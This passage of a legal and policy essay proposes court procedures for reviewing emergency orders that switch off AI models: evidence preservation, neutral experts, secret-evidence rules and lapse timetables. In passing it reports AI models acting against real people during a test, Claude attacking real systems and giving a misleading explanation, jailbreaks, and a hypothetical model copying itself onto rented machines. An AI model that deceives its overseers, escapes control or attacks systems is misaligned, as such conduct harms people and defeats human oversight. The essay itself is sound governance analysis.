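| Left unexamined | The voter list in Incheon and most of the commission's computers | The data behind the notes, and who had paid for the advertising |

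South Korea's court could take 111 days because martial law was already over and Yoon was suspended from office. A developer whose model is offline cannot wait that long, so a court reviewing an AI order needs its powers and experts in place on the first day.

### Witnesses and original data

The court should first secure the evidence, because many companies automatically delete logs after a few weeks. On the day a challenge arrives, the judge should be able to order the ministry, the developer, the cloud company and the alleged victim to preserve their records. An officer of the court can then copy the data and leave the machines running, which matters if one of them controls a water plant.

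The court also needs the power to summon the people who made the records. In the Northlake case, that means the contractor who prepared the transcript, the engineer on duty at the plant and the official who first proposed the order. The judge should be able to ask for witnesses neither side wants to call.

Some parties will refuse to cooperate. Yoon at first would not accept the court's papers, and the trial went ahead without him. A statute could let the judge assume that anything a party withholds without good reason would have hurt its case. That rule should cover developers as well as ministries, but the judge should not apply it automatically, because an intruder who attacked Northlake might also have wiped its logs.

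The AI Kill Switch Act, a U.S. bill, sends challenges to the D.C. Circuit, which normally hears no witnesses. Under 28 U.S.C. § 2347, an older statute on reviewing agency orders, the appeals court transfers a case to a trial court if the agency has held no hearing, the law does not require one, and the parties genuinely dispute an important fact. Congress could fix this problem by copying that provision into the bill and setting a deadline for the transfer.

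### The court's own experts

When each side hires an expert, the judge often hears two confident people contradict each other. Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets an American trial judge appoint a neutral expert, whom both sides may question. Judges rarely do this, partly because it takes time. In 1996 Judge Sam Pointer appointed four scientists to examine whether silicone breast implants caused disease, and they took about two years to report.

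The court should choose a panel for emergency orders in advance. It could keep a list of perhaps 20 people with security clearances who have agreed to start work within a day, and appoint three of them to each case. The ministry and the developer could each object to a name, but neither should be able to choose a replacement.

Neutral specialists will be hard to find, because many of the best work for a leading AI company, own shares in one or depend on one for research funding. The rules should exclude only people with a current financial interest in the developer or its competitors, since excluding everyone with any connection might leave nobody who understands the newest models. The others should have to disclose their connections, and at least one specialist should come from a neighbouring field such as digital forensics. In the water plant case, an expert on industrial control systems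 may be more useful than an expert on language models.

The judge should give the panel narrow questions whose answers other people can check, such as "Did commands from Northlake's servers change the chlorine dose at 2 a.m.?" If the judge asks "Is this model dangerous?", the experts may end up making the decision themselves. They should report in writing and answer questions from both sides, because they can make mistakes too. Even a test run in good faith can measure the wrong thing, as happened when Schnabl and colleagues' compressed model scored lower than the original.

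### Access to the model

A panel that can only type questions into Northlake's public website will learn little. The company could change the model overnight or block the panel's requests, and the panel would not see the model's full activity. The court should be able to order access to:

- the escrowed copy of the version in dispute
- the ability to switch off its safeguards, standing instructions and tools separately
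- complete logs of every run, including failed ones
- enough computing power to repeat the test as often as the ministry's claimed rate requires

Switching off each part separately would show which one mattered. In June 2026, the administration and Anthropic disagreed about how much a jailbreak had unlocked. A panel with this access could have run the same tasks on Fable 5 with its safeguards, jailbroken Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then compared the success rates. If the jailbroken Fable 5 had performed like Mythos 5, Sacks would have been largely right.

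The tests should run on machines with no internet connection. AISI left internet access on during its July exercise, and its models acted against real people. If a model attacked a stranger during a court's test, the court would have caused the kind of harm it was investigating.

The developer has good reason to fear that its weights will leak, perhaps to a competitor that later hires one of the experts. The panel can do nearly all this work by running the model inside the escrow keeper's building, without copying the weights. The experts could take away logs and results, and the law could bar them from working for a competitor for a year or two.

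### A rule against relying on one agency's summary

Analysts who write a summary decide what to leave out. The Romanian judges read that a campaign was coordinated and that a state was probably behind it. The claim of coordination could come fairly directly from account data, but the claim of state involvement was an inference, and a reader of the summary could not easily judge how strong that inference was.

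A statute could provide: "The court may not find that an event occurred, or who caused it, based solely on an agency's summary. It must examine the underlying data or hear a witness who has done so, and must seek at least one relevant record from outside the agency." A second agency's report that only repeats the summary would not count as an outside record. Judges could still use a summary to decide where to look, or to keep a short pause in place while waiting for the data.

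Intelligence agencies will object that the underlying data can reveal an informant or a method of interception. When it would, the court may have to hear the witness in private. But much of the evidence about an AI incident comes from ordinary companies, which hold their own copies. A judge who wants to know whether traffic reached the plant can ask the internet provider without learning anything about an agency's sources.

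A reviewing body that opens an inquiry without a challenger should appoint a lawyer to argue against its provisional view, with the same access to the evidence as it has. The Romanian judges acted on their own initiative, so they had no opponent to point out gaps.

### Whether judges can understand the evidence

Many officials would say that judges should not establish the facts for themselves because they lack technical competence. The worry is reasonable, since AI models change within months, specialists disagree about basic questions such as whether a model has intentions, and a judge may believe whichever expert is more fluent. A judge who wrongly restores a dangerous model could also do far more damage than one who misunderstands a patent.

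Ministers, like judges, are rarely engineers. The realistic choice is between a minister whose advisers may all have read the same report and a judge who has independent experts and hears each side challenge the other's evidence. Technically skilled people can also make mistakes because they want a particular answer to be true. Anthropic knew its own models better than anyone, but it still accepted Claude's written explanation for attacking real systems at first.

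A judge or lawyer can ask many useful questions with little technical knowledge. The important facts in Baek's testimony were that the NIS had inspected about 5% of the equipment and found no trace of an intrusion. Any lawyer could have asked about both. A judge can ask how many times the testers ran the model, whether they kept the failed runs and who typed the commands, and learns something even if the ministry's witness cannot answer.

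The objection is much stronger for forecasts. A judge cannot learn by questioning how many water plants a model would attack next month, and the court's experts may not know either. The redrafted trigger therefore leaves forecasts to the minister, as long as they are reasonable. If the experts have tested the same copy of the model and still disagree about what happened, the judge can decide the point by the burden of proof, which should be on the government under an emergency power.

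## Secret evidence and the company's right to answer

Neutral experts and a copy of the model do not help Northlake much if the ministry gives the judge a file that the company is not allowed to read. The ministry could have a good reason to withhold it, since the file might contain a jailbreak that would let anyone use the model to attack a water plant, or the name of an informant in a foreign hacking group. Lawyers use the term "closed evidence" for evidence that the court sees but the affected party does not.

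Secret evidence is the easiest kind to fake. A forged transcript often contains a mistake, such as a command that the model's software did not support until a month later. Northlake's engineers would probably spot that within minutes, but a judge might never notice. If the transcript stays secret, the forger only has to fool people who don't know the system.

Exploits and informants need different treatment. An exploit, a working method of attack, is dangerous if the public learns it, but the developer needs to know it to repair the model. The developer does not need an informant's name for that. In June 2026, officials gave Anthropic only "verbal evidence" of the Fable jailbreak. Amazon's researchers had already reported the jailbreak to Anthropic, so secrecy was a poor reason for telling Anthropic so little.

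### Telling the company what it has to answer

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Britain detained foreign nationals whom ministers suspected of terrorism but could not lawfully deport. A special tribunal heard their appeals and relied heavily on secret evidence that the detainees could not see. In *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights asked whether each man had known enough to answer the case against him. It accepted that the state could keep all the underlying evidence secret if the allegations it disclosed were specific enough. A man who learns that he allegedly attended a training camp at a stated place between stated dates can offer an alibi without knowing who reported him. But the hearing is unfair if he is told only general assertions and the tribunal relies mainly on secret evidence.

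The judges applied this test to nine detainees. Five had received details such as meetings with named suspects on particular dates, and the judges found that they could defend themselves. Two knew little more than that they were accused of belonging to certain extremist groups, which the judges found too vague. The other two had seen evidence that they had raised or moved money, but not the evidence connecting the money to terrorism, and the judges found that unfair too.

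A ministry could easily treat Northlake like those last two men. It might publish the firewall logs, which prove that somebody changed the chlorine dose, but keep secret the evidence that Northlake's model did it, which is the allegation Northlake needs to answer.

| What the ministry tells Northlake | What Northlake can do |
|---|---|
| "Your model threatens critical infrastructure" | Deny it |
| "Your model attacked a water plant this spring" | Search months of logs without knowing what to look for |
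| "At 2 a.m. on Tuesday 3 March, your newest model changed the chlorine dose at a water plant" | Check which sessions were running, look for commands to the plant, and identify the account |

None of these statements names the person who reported the attack. A statute should expressly require something like the third. The European judges set a high standard partly because the men had been detained for a long time, and a court might otherwise set a lower one for a company that has lost only revenue.

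A summary describes the evidence without letting anyone examine it, which is a serious weakness. If somebody forged the transcript, an honest official will write an accurate summary of the forgery. Northlake can reply that its logs show no such session, but somebody still has to compare the logs with the transcript.

### Special advocates

A special advocate is a lawyer with a security clearance who reads the closed evidence and argues for the absent party. In the British detention cases, the solicitor-general, a government law officer, appointed the special advocates. They could question the state's witnesses, press for more disclosure and argue that the evidence was weak. But once they had read the closed file, they could not speak to the detainee or his lawyers again without the tribunal's permission. Nine of the 13 special advocates then serving told a parliamentary committee that this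 made it very hard to represent anyone.

The restriction would do even more damage in an AI case. A lawyer reading the Northlake transcript would not know that one of its commands came from a later version of the software. Northlake's engineers would know, but the lawyer could not ask them.

Canada once had a better arrangement, in which the committee that reviewed deportations on security grounds had its own cleared counsel, who could stay in touch with the person and his lawyers even after reading the secret file. A question can give away the secret that prompted it, but a statute could reduce that danger by sending the advocate's questions through the judge, who would first let the ministry object. A question such as "When did your software first support this command?" reveals almost nothing about an informant. The advocate should also have a cleared technical assistant who has no connection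 with the ministry.

Even a good advocate sees only what the government puts in the file, and officials may leave out the documents that hurt their case, as US officials did with wartime reports about Japanese Americans. The ministry should therefore have to certify that it has searched for evidence against the order and given all of it to the advocate.

### A judge reading alone

Some courts simply let the judge read the secret file. Indian judges have often done this with documents the government submits in a sealed cover. In January 2022 the Indian government refused to renew the licence of Media One, a news channel in Kerala, because the Home Ministry had denied it a security clearance. The company, Madhyamam Broadcasting, never received the reasons. Judges in Kerala read the sealed file and ruled for the government.

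The Supreme Court of India (2023) read the same file and found little in it. The Intelligence Bureau had objected to the channel's constitutionally protected criticism of the government. It had also listed shareholders who allegedly sympathised with an Islamic organisation, but the organisation was not banned and the file contained no evidence connecting the shareholders to it. Years earlier, the Home Ministry had considered similar remarks about the company and still cleared it. The court ordered the government to renew the licence. It accepted that some secrets need protection, but said that officials must produce material showing the need for secrecy and must normally give the other side at least a summary of their reasons.

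This was a success for a judge reading alone, but it depended on which judges read the file. It also worked because the flaw was missing evidence, which a careful reader can notice without help, whereas a forged transcript leaves no such gap. The Indian judges quoted Lord Kerr, who wrote in a 2011 British case that evidence "insulated from challenge may positively mislead". A judge who has read everything in the file may feel well informed even though one side chose and arranged all of it.

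The European judges had earlier allowed a trial judge to read secret material alone when the prosecution did not intend to rely on it and the judge only had to decide whether to disclose it. They had found the same method unfair when the material might affect a question of fact that the judge had to decide. By the same distinction, a judge reviewing an AI order could safely read secret material alone to decide whether a secrecy claim is justified, but not to decide whether the model attacked the plant.

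### Showing the evidence to the company in confidence

A judge can also order the ministry to show the evidence to a few named people at the company, perhaps two lawyers and a security engineer. They may use it only for the case, and the judge can punish them if they leak it. American courts regularly protect trade secrets this way. Of these methods, only this one shows the original evidence to someone who knows the model well, so it protects best against forgery.

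Showing the evidence to the company's engineers works particularly well for exploits, since the company needs that information anyway. The ministry may fear that Northlake will alter its logs to fit the evidence, but the court can secure copies of the logs first. A leak is harder to deal with because punishment can't make the information secret again. Evidence from a competitor may also contain that competitor's secrets, which an engineer can't forget after seeing them.

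The government usually decides who gets clearance to see classified evidence, so it could refuse to clear anyone the company chooses. Such a refusal would have been hard to justify in Anthropic's case, because the Pentagon had vetted the company for top secret work before calling it a supply chain risk. A statute could require the ministry to clear a few people at each large developer in advance.

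### What American companies can demand

American courts have given companies a firm right to see unclassified evidence but hardly any right to see classified evidence. The D.C. Circuit's *Ralls v CFIUS* (2014) concerned Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, which had bought four windfarm projects in Oregon. On the advice of CFIUS, a committee that reviews foreign investment, President Obama ordered the company to sell the projects for reasons of national security. Ralls had been able to make its case to the committee, but without knowing what evidence it had to answer.

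The judges held that the Constitution entitled Ralls to notice of the action, access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it. They did not require the government to disclose classified evidence. The statute barred courts from reviewing the president's findings, but the judges still ruled on the procedure. A developer that receives an export-control order like June 2026's could try the same argument, even though Congress has excluded most other challenges.

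The trial court then ordered CFIUS to give Ralls the unclassified information and a chance to answer in writing, and then to make a new recommendation, according to *Judge Orders CFIUS to Disclose Unclassified Information to Ralls*, published by the law firm Wiley. Mondaq's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review* reports that the government claimed privilege over parts of only two documents and released a large amount of other evidence. The government could apparently have released most of that evidence at the start.

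The D.C. Circuit applied this right again on 18 August 2026, in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, to a Pentagon list of "Chinese military companies." Hesai makes laser sensors for cars. Being listed damages a company's reputation and disqualifies it from certain federal contracts, and the statute contains no provision on hearings. The judges held that the Secretary had to show Hesai the unclassified material he intended to use, and give it a meaningful chance to respond, before making the listing final.

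The Pentagon argued that companies given advance notice might hide their ties to foreign governments. The judges wanted a specific reason to fear this from Hesai, which was publicly traded and already knew of the Pentagon's interest. The Pentagon had first listed it in January 2024, and the case concerned a second listing that October. The judges recognised that the government can sometimes act before giving notice. In an older case, officials had seized a yacht without notice because the owner could have sailed it away. An AI ministry might similarly show that Northlake would publish its weights if warned, but it would need evidence about Northlake, not just a general appeal to national security.

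The Pentagon also argued that Hesai had not shown what it would have said if given the chance to respond. The judges replied that they could not assume a response would have made no difference. Nine days later, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied on *Hesai* in her ruling for Anthropic. She found that the Pentagon's case depended on a misunderstanding of the technology that Anthropic could easily have corrected. Secrecy did not justify denying Anthropic that chance, because the government had by then filed its entire record in public.

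Hesai's victory was limited, because the judges left the company on the list while the Pentagon fixed the procedure. If an AI developer won in the same way, its model could stay switched off.

None of these rulings settles whether a court may decide a case on classified evidence. In *TikTok v Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that would ban the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. The government had filed classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers could not see, but the justices relied only on the public record. Justice Neil Gorsuch welcomed this, writing that secret evidence raises "obvious constitutional concerns". Judges reviewing an AI order should also consider the public evidence first, since they won't need the classified evidence if the public evidence is enough.

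### What withholding should cost the government

European judges have gone further, and a government that withholds its reasons or evidence now risks losing in court. In 2001 the UN Security Council listed the Saudi businessman Yassin Kadi as an associate of Osama bin Laden, and the EU froze his assets. The EU's highest court annulled the freeze in 2008 because nobody had told him the reasons for it. The European Commission then sent him a short summary of the reasons and kept the freeze.

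In a second ruling in 2013, usually called *Kadi II*, the court held that the authorities must prove at least one reason sufficient to support the measure. They cannot use secrecy to keep evidence from the judges, and if they produce none, the judges must decide without it. The Commission had produced no evidence to support the summary, and Kadi had answered it in detail, so he won.

The court added that evidence may deserve less weight if the person concerned has had no chance to answer it. The earlier forgery example shows why. A perfect-looking report raised the probability of danger from 5% to just over 50%, and no higher, because somebody forged one for one harmless model in 20. Now suppose that Northlake can examine each report and would expose four forgeries out of five. A forged report then survives for only one harmless model in 100, so a surviving report is 100 times as likely if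 the danger is real as if it is not. The odds of danger rise from 1:19 to 100:19, a probability of 84%. The same report would justify a permanent recall only after it had survived the company's examination. An honest ministry therefore has a good reason to disclose as much as it can.

Another way to penalise secrecy is to remove the secret document from the case, so that neither side nor the judge can use it. The Supreme Court of India prefers this method, known as public interest immunity, partly because officials will claim secrecy less often if it means they can't use the document. But the method discourages secrecy only when the government needs the document, because removing one that would help the other side benefits the government.

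*United States v Reynolds* (1953) established the modern American state secrets privilege. In 1948 an Air Force B-29 crashed in Georgia during a test of secret electronic equipment. The widows of three civilian engineers sued and asked for the accident report. The Air Force said that releasing it would endanger national security. The trial judge offered to read it privately, and when the government refused, he ruled for the widows. The Supreme Court reversed his ruling by six votes to three without reading the report. It held that judges should not insist on seeing a document, even in private, when there is a reasonable danger of exposing military secrets. The widows later settled for less than the trial court had awarded.

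In 2000 the daughter of one of the engineers found the declassified report online. It described an engine fire and the Air Force's failure to make changes that its own orders required and that would have reduced the risk of fire. It contained no details of the secret equipment. The families tried to reopen the case, but a federal appeals court refused in 2005 because officials might honestly have feared that facts about the aircraft and its mission would help an enemy. The report does not prove that anybody lied to the Supreme Court, but it does show that the justices accepted a claim about a document that would have greatly helped the widows. Any judge who read it could have asked why an engine fire had to be secret.

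An AI statute should therefore bar a court from accepting a secrecy claim about a document it has not read. If the court agrees that a document must stay secret but Northlake needs it to defend itself on some point, the court should assume that the document supports Northlake on that point. The ministry may then lose its order because of the secrecy, even when the secrecy is justified.

### The government's reply

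Intelligence officials would say that these rules underestimate how much a small disclosure can reveal. If only four people knew when an attack would happen, a summary that gives the time may identify the informant. A foreign intelligence service may stop sharing information if a court can release it. AI companies also employ people from many countries and are targets for spies. A judge who sees one harmless-looking document does not know what a hostile service could learn by combining it with others.

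British ministers faced this choice after the European ruling. UKSCBlog's *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF and Others* explains that all nine Law Lords who heard the next case followed the ruling and required ministers to tell people under control orders enough about the allegations against them to instruct their advocates. These orders imposed restrictions such as curfews. Lord Hoffmann, one of the nine, thought the European judges were wrong and followed them only because he had to. Ministers then gave up at least two control orders rather than disclose the evidence, which put the public at risk if those men were dangerous.

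The reply is persuasive about informants and intercepted messages, but much less so about exploits and test results, which the developer can usually see without endangering anybody. In AI cases, the court's experts can also check a secret source's claim by testing an escrowed model. Terrorism cases have no equivalent, because nobody can rerun a suspect's past. If an informant says that Northlake's model can break into water plants, the ministry can keep the informant secret, tell the experts what to test and rely on their results.

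This does not help when the disputed question is who carried out a past attack and only an informant knows. The ministry would then have to disclose the core of the allegation, find other evidence or let the order end. Some justified orders would fail as a result, which is a serious drawback, but without the rule a minister could keep any model offline by citing an informant who does not exist.

### An order of steps for a secret exploit

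When the evidence is a secret exploit, a statute could set out these steps:

1. The ministry deposits hashes of the exploit, the transcripts and the failed attempts with the court. The judge secures copies of Northlake's logs.
2. The ministry privately gives Northlake's security staff the exploit, including the exact prompts, the model's version and settings, and the number of attempts. If the exploit also works on competitors' models, their developers receive it too.
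3. Northlake tries to reproduce the result and states in writing what it accepts, what it disputes and what it can repair. The court's experts repeat the test on the escrowed copy.
4. The ministry publishes a notice that states what the model did, when, and which conditions of the trigger this met. The notice leaves out the technique.
5. For each document that it still wants to withhold, the ministry explains under oath what harm disclosure would cause. The judge reads the document as well as the explanation, and orders the ministry to release a redacted version or a summary wherever possible.
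6. Northlake's cleared lawyers and engineer read what remains in confidence, unless the ministry gives a specific reason why even they should not.
7. The court examines the rest at a closed hearing. A special advocate with a technical assistant questions the ministry's witnesses and can send questions to Northlake through the judge.
8. The judge gives public reasons and keeps a sealed version for later courts. The order cannot stand if it depends mainly on allegations that Northlake had no real chance to answer.

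A dispute over an ordinary jailbreak should rarely get past the fifth step, because the developer would already have nearly all the evidence. Open-weight models are harder, because the developer cannot fix copies already downloaded. The jailbreak technique may then have to stay out of public documents for much longer, but the developer can still check whether it works.

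## Acting first and proving the case afterwards

The steps for handling a secret exploit would take at least several days, but a model that has escaped its developer's control could do its damage in an afternoon. Suppose Northlake's model is copying itself onto rented machines and the number of copies doubles every 20 minutes. If the minister has to wait three hours while a judge reads the file, engineers will have 512 copies to find instead of one. US government lawyers made a similar argument when they defended emergency orders for power plants. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, they insisted the government should not have to wait for blackouts, because by then it would be too late to respond.

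A law can let the minister stop the model at once on thin evidence, since a mistaken pause of a few days does much less harm than a missed catastrophe. But urgency in the first hours doesn't justify leaving the court out for the next three months, so the law can also make the order lapse unless the government proves more of its case by fixed dates.

The automatic lapse matters because it determines who gains from delay. Officials who were slow or had no evidence to show would lose their order. Lutnick's June order, by contrast, ran "until further notice", so Anthropic had to persuade officials to end it, and Fable 5 stayed off for 19 days. The AI Kill Switch Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, sets no expiry date for orders either. Requesting reconsideration does not pause an order, and a company that disobeys risks a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

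### A timetable for one order

The central step is a confirmation hearing soon after an order takes effect. The government must prove its case at the hearing, or the order ends.

| Deadline | What has to happen | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | The minister signs a short record and orders a pause | There is no order |
| Hour 1 | The ministry, the developer, the cloud company and the alleged victim freeze their evidence | The court may assume that missing evidence would have hurt whoever lost it |
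| Hour 48 | The ministry completes its written reasons and states what would let the model restart | The order lapses |
| Day 7 | The government proves its case at the confirmation hearing | The order lapses |
| Day 30 | The legislature votes to continue the order | The order lapses |
| Day 90 | The government obtains a permanent recall, on clear and convincing evidence | The order expires and the model returns |

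The first order may rest on a single source, so it should allow only reversible measures. The minister could throttle the model, suspend it or cut the power to its machines, but could not have its weights deleted.

Acting fast can destroy evidence, because cutting a machine's power erases its working memory. AISI's replay of its July incident started from a saved summary of what Mythos 5 had been doing. The order should require engineers to save the model's state before cutting the power if they can do it within minutes and the model is not still spreading. The Kill Switch Act requires the company to preserve its weights and telemetry, the activity data its systems collect. It places no such duty on the government, which may hold the only original of a disputed transcript.

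The ministry should name a test that the developer, Northlake, can pass to restart the model, such as the reported jailbreak failing in 500 attempts. Once Northlake announces a repair, the ministry could have three days to repeat the test and object. If it doesn't object, the model goes back online.

The legislature's vote is the most debatable step. It makes elected politicians share responsibility for a long shutdown, and they can weigh the harm to the public more legitimately than a judge can. But a governing party usually supports its own minister, and a vote about one company invites its competitors to lobby. The vote should therefore be required in addition to the hearing, not in place of it. The order should expire unless members vote to continue it, since otherwise it would stay in force whenever they were too busy or too divided to act.

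### Choosing the length of each period

Short pauses limit the harm from false alarms. In the earlier example, 19 of the ministry's 20 pauses were mistaken. Those 19 models are offline for a total of 133 days if each hearing is held on day 7, and 570 days if it is held on day 30. A developer also becomes more willing to settle the longer its main product is offline.

Longer periods reduce the risk of releasing a dangerous model before testing is finished. Suppose independent testers can complete 200 runs every three days on the model from the earlier example, which breaks in once in 200 runs. On day 3, there is a 37% chance that they have seen no break-in. By day 7, after about 467 runs, the chance is 10%. The judge could allow one extra week if the court's own experts ask for it, which would bring the chance below 1%.

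A week between a suspension and the court hearing is a reasonable compromise. Throttling does less harm, so a law could allow two weeks. A takeover of a laboratory should go before a judge within a day or two, because officials may learn things inside that they cannot unlearn.

### Three real clocks

| Law | First period | What extends it | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Emergencies Act | One year | A notice from the president | If somebody sues |
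| Colombia's Constitution, Article 215 | Up to 30 days | A new decree, up to 90 days in a calendar year | Automatic |
| Canada's Emergencies Act (public order emergencies) | 30 days | A cabinet decision that both houses must confirm | If somebody sues |

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to control the president's use of emergency powers. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* explains that a declaration expires after a year unless the president renews it, and that there is no limit on renewals. President Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, during the hostage crisis. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026) extended it on 3 November for a 48th year, on the grounds that relations with Iran have not returned to normal and the two countries are still carrying out agreements from 1981.

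The Brennan Center for Justice's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists 91 declarations up to June 2026. One dates from August 2001, when the main export-control law was about to expire. Congress passed a replacement in 2018, but the president still renewed the emergency in August 2025 because a few remaining sanctions provisions depend on it. A second Iran emergency technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came late, and the president then renewed it anyway. An AI statute should therefore say that the developer may switch its model back on at the hour of expiry without asking anyone, because few companies would risk $20 million a day on their own reading of a deadline.

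Congress can end an emergency early, but the president can veto its resolution, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end the emergency at the southern border, and President Trump vetoed both resolutions.

Colombia's Constitutional Court reviews emergency decrees automatically, without waiting for a lawsuit. The government must send the court a decree the day after issuing it, and if it doesn't, the court takes up the case anyway. On 22 December 2025 President Gustavo Petro's government declared an economic emergency, citing eight facts, including the failure of two finance bills in Congress, unpaid court judgments and a rainy season. The Corte Constitucional de Colombia's *Sentencia C-075 de 2026* (2026) struck the decree down on 9 April. The judges first ask whether the alleged facts are real, and then whether they are new and unexpected.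 Seven of the eight failed the second test. A finance bill can always fail, for instance, and the government had known about the unpaid judgments for years. The eighth, worsening public security, belonged under a different kind of emergency.

Colombia's Constitutional Court had gathered written evidence from ten experts. One, Hugo Palacios Mejía, accepted that the treasury had been short of cash around August but pointed to reports of a marked improvement by January. The court also requires the government to give reasons, which may be brief, and does not let it supply them later through evidence in the case. The court struck down the decree and later ruled that another decree issued under it was therefore invalid too. An AI law should work the same way, so that an order to a cloud company ends when the order against the developer does.

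Automatic review was slow, however, and the final ruling came 108 days after the decree. The Corte Constitucional de Colombia's *Comunicado 01* (2026) announced a provisional suspension on 29 January, 38 days after the decree, when the 30 days declared for the emergency had already passed. Colombia One's *Colombia's Constitutional Court Temporarily Halts Petro's Economic Emergency* (2026) cites press reports that the court had never suspended an economic emergency before. Critics thought the court had no power to do so, and Sur's *El ocaso del principio de legalidad* called the suspension arbitrary. A drafter who borrows automatic review should add a deadline and expressly let the court suspend an order while it considers the case.

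Canada's Parliament acted much faster than its courts. The cabinet must put a motion before each house within seven sitting days of declaring an emergency, and the emergency ends if either house rejects the motion. In 2022 the House of Commons approved the convoy emergency by 185 votes to 151, a week after the declaration. The police had already cleared the streets of Ottawa by then, which suggests a parliamentary vote is a weak check on whether an emergency still exists. The Senate was still debating when the government ended the emergency two days after the House vote.

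The Act requires a public inquiry to start within 60 days of the emergency's end and report within 360. Justice Paul Rouleau heard more than 70 witnesses in the autumn of 2022, including the prime minister, and reported the following February. He reluctantly sided with the government. The appeal judges ruled against it almost four years after the emergency. They also found the freezing of bank accounts unconstitutional, as JURIST's *Canada appeals court finds 2022 Emergencies Act invocation unreasonable* (2026) notes. The inquiry's papers helped the courts, but the government had chosen the commissioner, and it refused to release the legal advice behind its reading of the Act.

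For AI, the inquiry should follow every emergency order, even one the minister withdraws before the hearing. Otherwise a minister with weak evidence could pause a model for six days, withdraw the order and never have to explain it.

### Stopping endless renewals

A ministry that loses at the confirmation hearing could sign an identical order the next morning. The US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), did something similar in the 1970s, when it could suspend trading in a share for up to ten days without a hearing. Because it suspected that somebody was manipulating shares in a company called Canadian Javelin, it issued 37 orders in a row, which stopped trading for just over a year. Samuel Sloan, who owned 13 shares, challenged the orders and argued his own case.

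In *SEC v. Sloan* (1978), the SEC defended its repeated ten-day suspensions of trading in a stock by saying that it had checked every ten days whether the suspension was still necessary. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the SEC could suspend trading for only ten days for any single set of circumstances, however often it checked. The SEC also offered three separate reasons for the suspensions, but the justices pointed out that this still left 34 orders without a separate reason. If the SEC needed more time, it could use the ten days to prepare a court case or start a procedure that included a hearing.

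A time limit gives much less protection when the statute allows renewal. In May 2025 the US Energy Department ordered a Michigan coal plant to stay open for 90 days, just before its planned closure. Under the Federal Power Act, emergency orders that may conflict with environmental rules must expire within 90 days, but Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026) notes that the department may renew them. A year later the department issued its fifth order for the plant, bringing the total to 444 days, according to EDF's *Trump administration illegally extends costly Michigan coal plant* (2026). By contrast, when a heatwave strained the grid in the Carolinas, the department ordered a power company to run its plants near full output for two days, as Utility Dive reported.

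In September 2026, three D.C. Circuit judges ruled against the department in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy*. They held that the power covers only a risk of substantial harm that calls for immediate action by the department itself. State regulators and the regional grid operator had already approved the plant's closure and its replacements. The order had expired more than a year before the ruling, but American courts can still hear challenges to expired measures that were too short to review in time and are likely to recur. The justices had also applied this doctrine in *Sloan*.

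An AI statute could bar renewal in these words: "After an order lapses, the minister may not make another concerning the same model unless the court finds that new evidence shows the trigger is met." Evidence would be new if it concerned a later event, or if the ministry could not reasonably have obtained it before the hearing. A new summary of the old transcript would not count. If Northlake's model attacked another plant the day after the hearing, that attack would count, and the minister could act within minutes and go to court afterwards.

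The bar should also cover orders that another official makes under another law on the same facts. An American emergency that protected Russian uranium funds from seizure expired in 2013, but the president had declared another in 2012 with the same practical effect. All orders about a model should share one 90-day limit in any 12 months. Colombia's limit runs by calendar year, so a government could in theory use the last 90 days of one year and the first 90 of the next.

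The drawback of this rule is that a ministry may lose its case against a dangerous model because its lawyers were careless or its tests happened to miss the danger, and then have no new evidence to present. It should be able to appeal, and the appeal court should be able to keep the pause in place for three more days. After that, the danger would remain until somebody found better evidence.

### Who pays for a mistaken order

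Canary Media reported that the lawyer for the Michigan plant's owner put the net cost of the orders at $43 million. Opponents estimated much more. The company wants to recover its costs from electricity customers, not from the department that gave the orders. An official who can impose such costs without paying for them has little reason to look for a cheaper measure. Having to pay compensation would give the official a reason. An AI developer that expects to be paid for a mistaken order also has less reason to resist in the first hour, when its cooperation matters most.

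The argument against compensation is that a ministry would pay for its false alarms but not receive the value of the disasters it prevents. By the earlier formula, a three-month suspension was worth ordering once the probability of danger passed 20%. If the ministry had to pay the full cost of a mistake but got credit for only a tenth of the harm it prevented, it would wait until the probability reached about 71%. Compensation may also fail to deter the worst officials, because the money comes from taxpayers and a minister with a grudge may be willing to spend it.

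Under Canada's Emergencies Act, the government must pay reasonable compensation to people who suffer losses from emergency measures, even lawful ones, but officials who acted in good faith are not personally liable. Colombia's Constitution is stricter with individuals and makes the president and ministers answerable for declaring an emergency without grounds. The Kill Switch Act contains no compensation clause.

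Tying compensation to the timetable could keep most of the deterrence without making ministers hesitate at the start. If an order proves mistaken, a central fund could pay for direct losses in the first seven days, so that the ministry's own budget doesn't affect the decision to act. The ministry should pay for losses after the confirmation hearing from its own budget, including lost profits, because by then it has had time to check. Customers such as hospitals should be able to claim the cost of switching to another model. A developer that hid evidence or caused the incident by breaking safety rules should get nothing.

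## When the government's evidence turns out to be false

A developer can claim compensation only after somebody has shown that the order was mistaken, and that can take decades. In 1942 the US government forced more than 100,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, from their West Coast homes into camps. Forty years passed before researchers found proof that officials had altered some of the evidence for this policy and withheld other evidence from the Supreme Court.

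### Hirabayashi and Korematsu

Lieutenant General John DeWitt, the army commander for the western states, gave the orders. Gordon Hirabayashi, a student in Seattle, broke DeWitt's night curfew and refused to report for removal. Fred Korematsu stayed in a part of California that DeWitt had closed to people of Japanese ancestry. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld Hirabayashi's curfew conviction in June 1943 and upheld Korematsu's conviction by six votes to three in December 1944.

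In Hirabayashi's case, government lawyers admitted that the court record contained no full account of the facts behind the orders, and asked the justices to rely on official documents instead. They argued that some Japanese Americans might help an invasion, and that there had been no time to hold individual hearings to find out which ones. The justices deferred to what they took to be DeWitt's military judgement.

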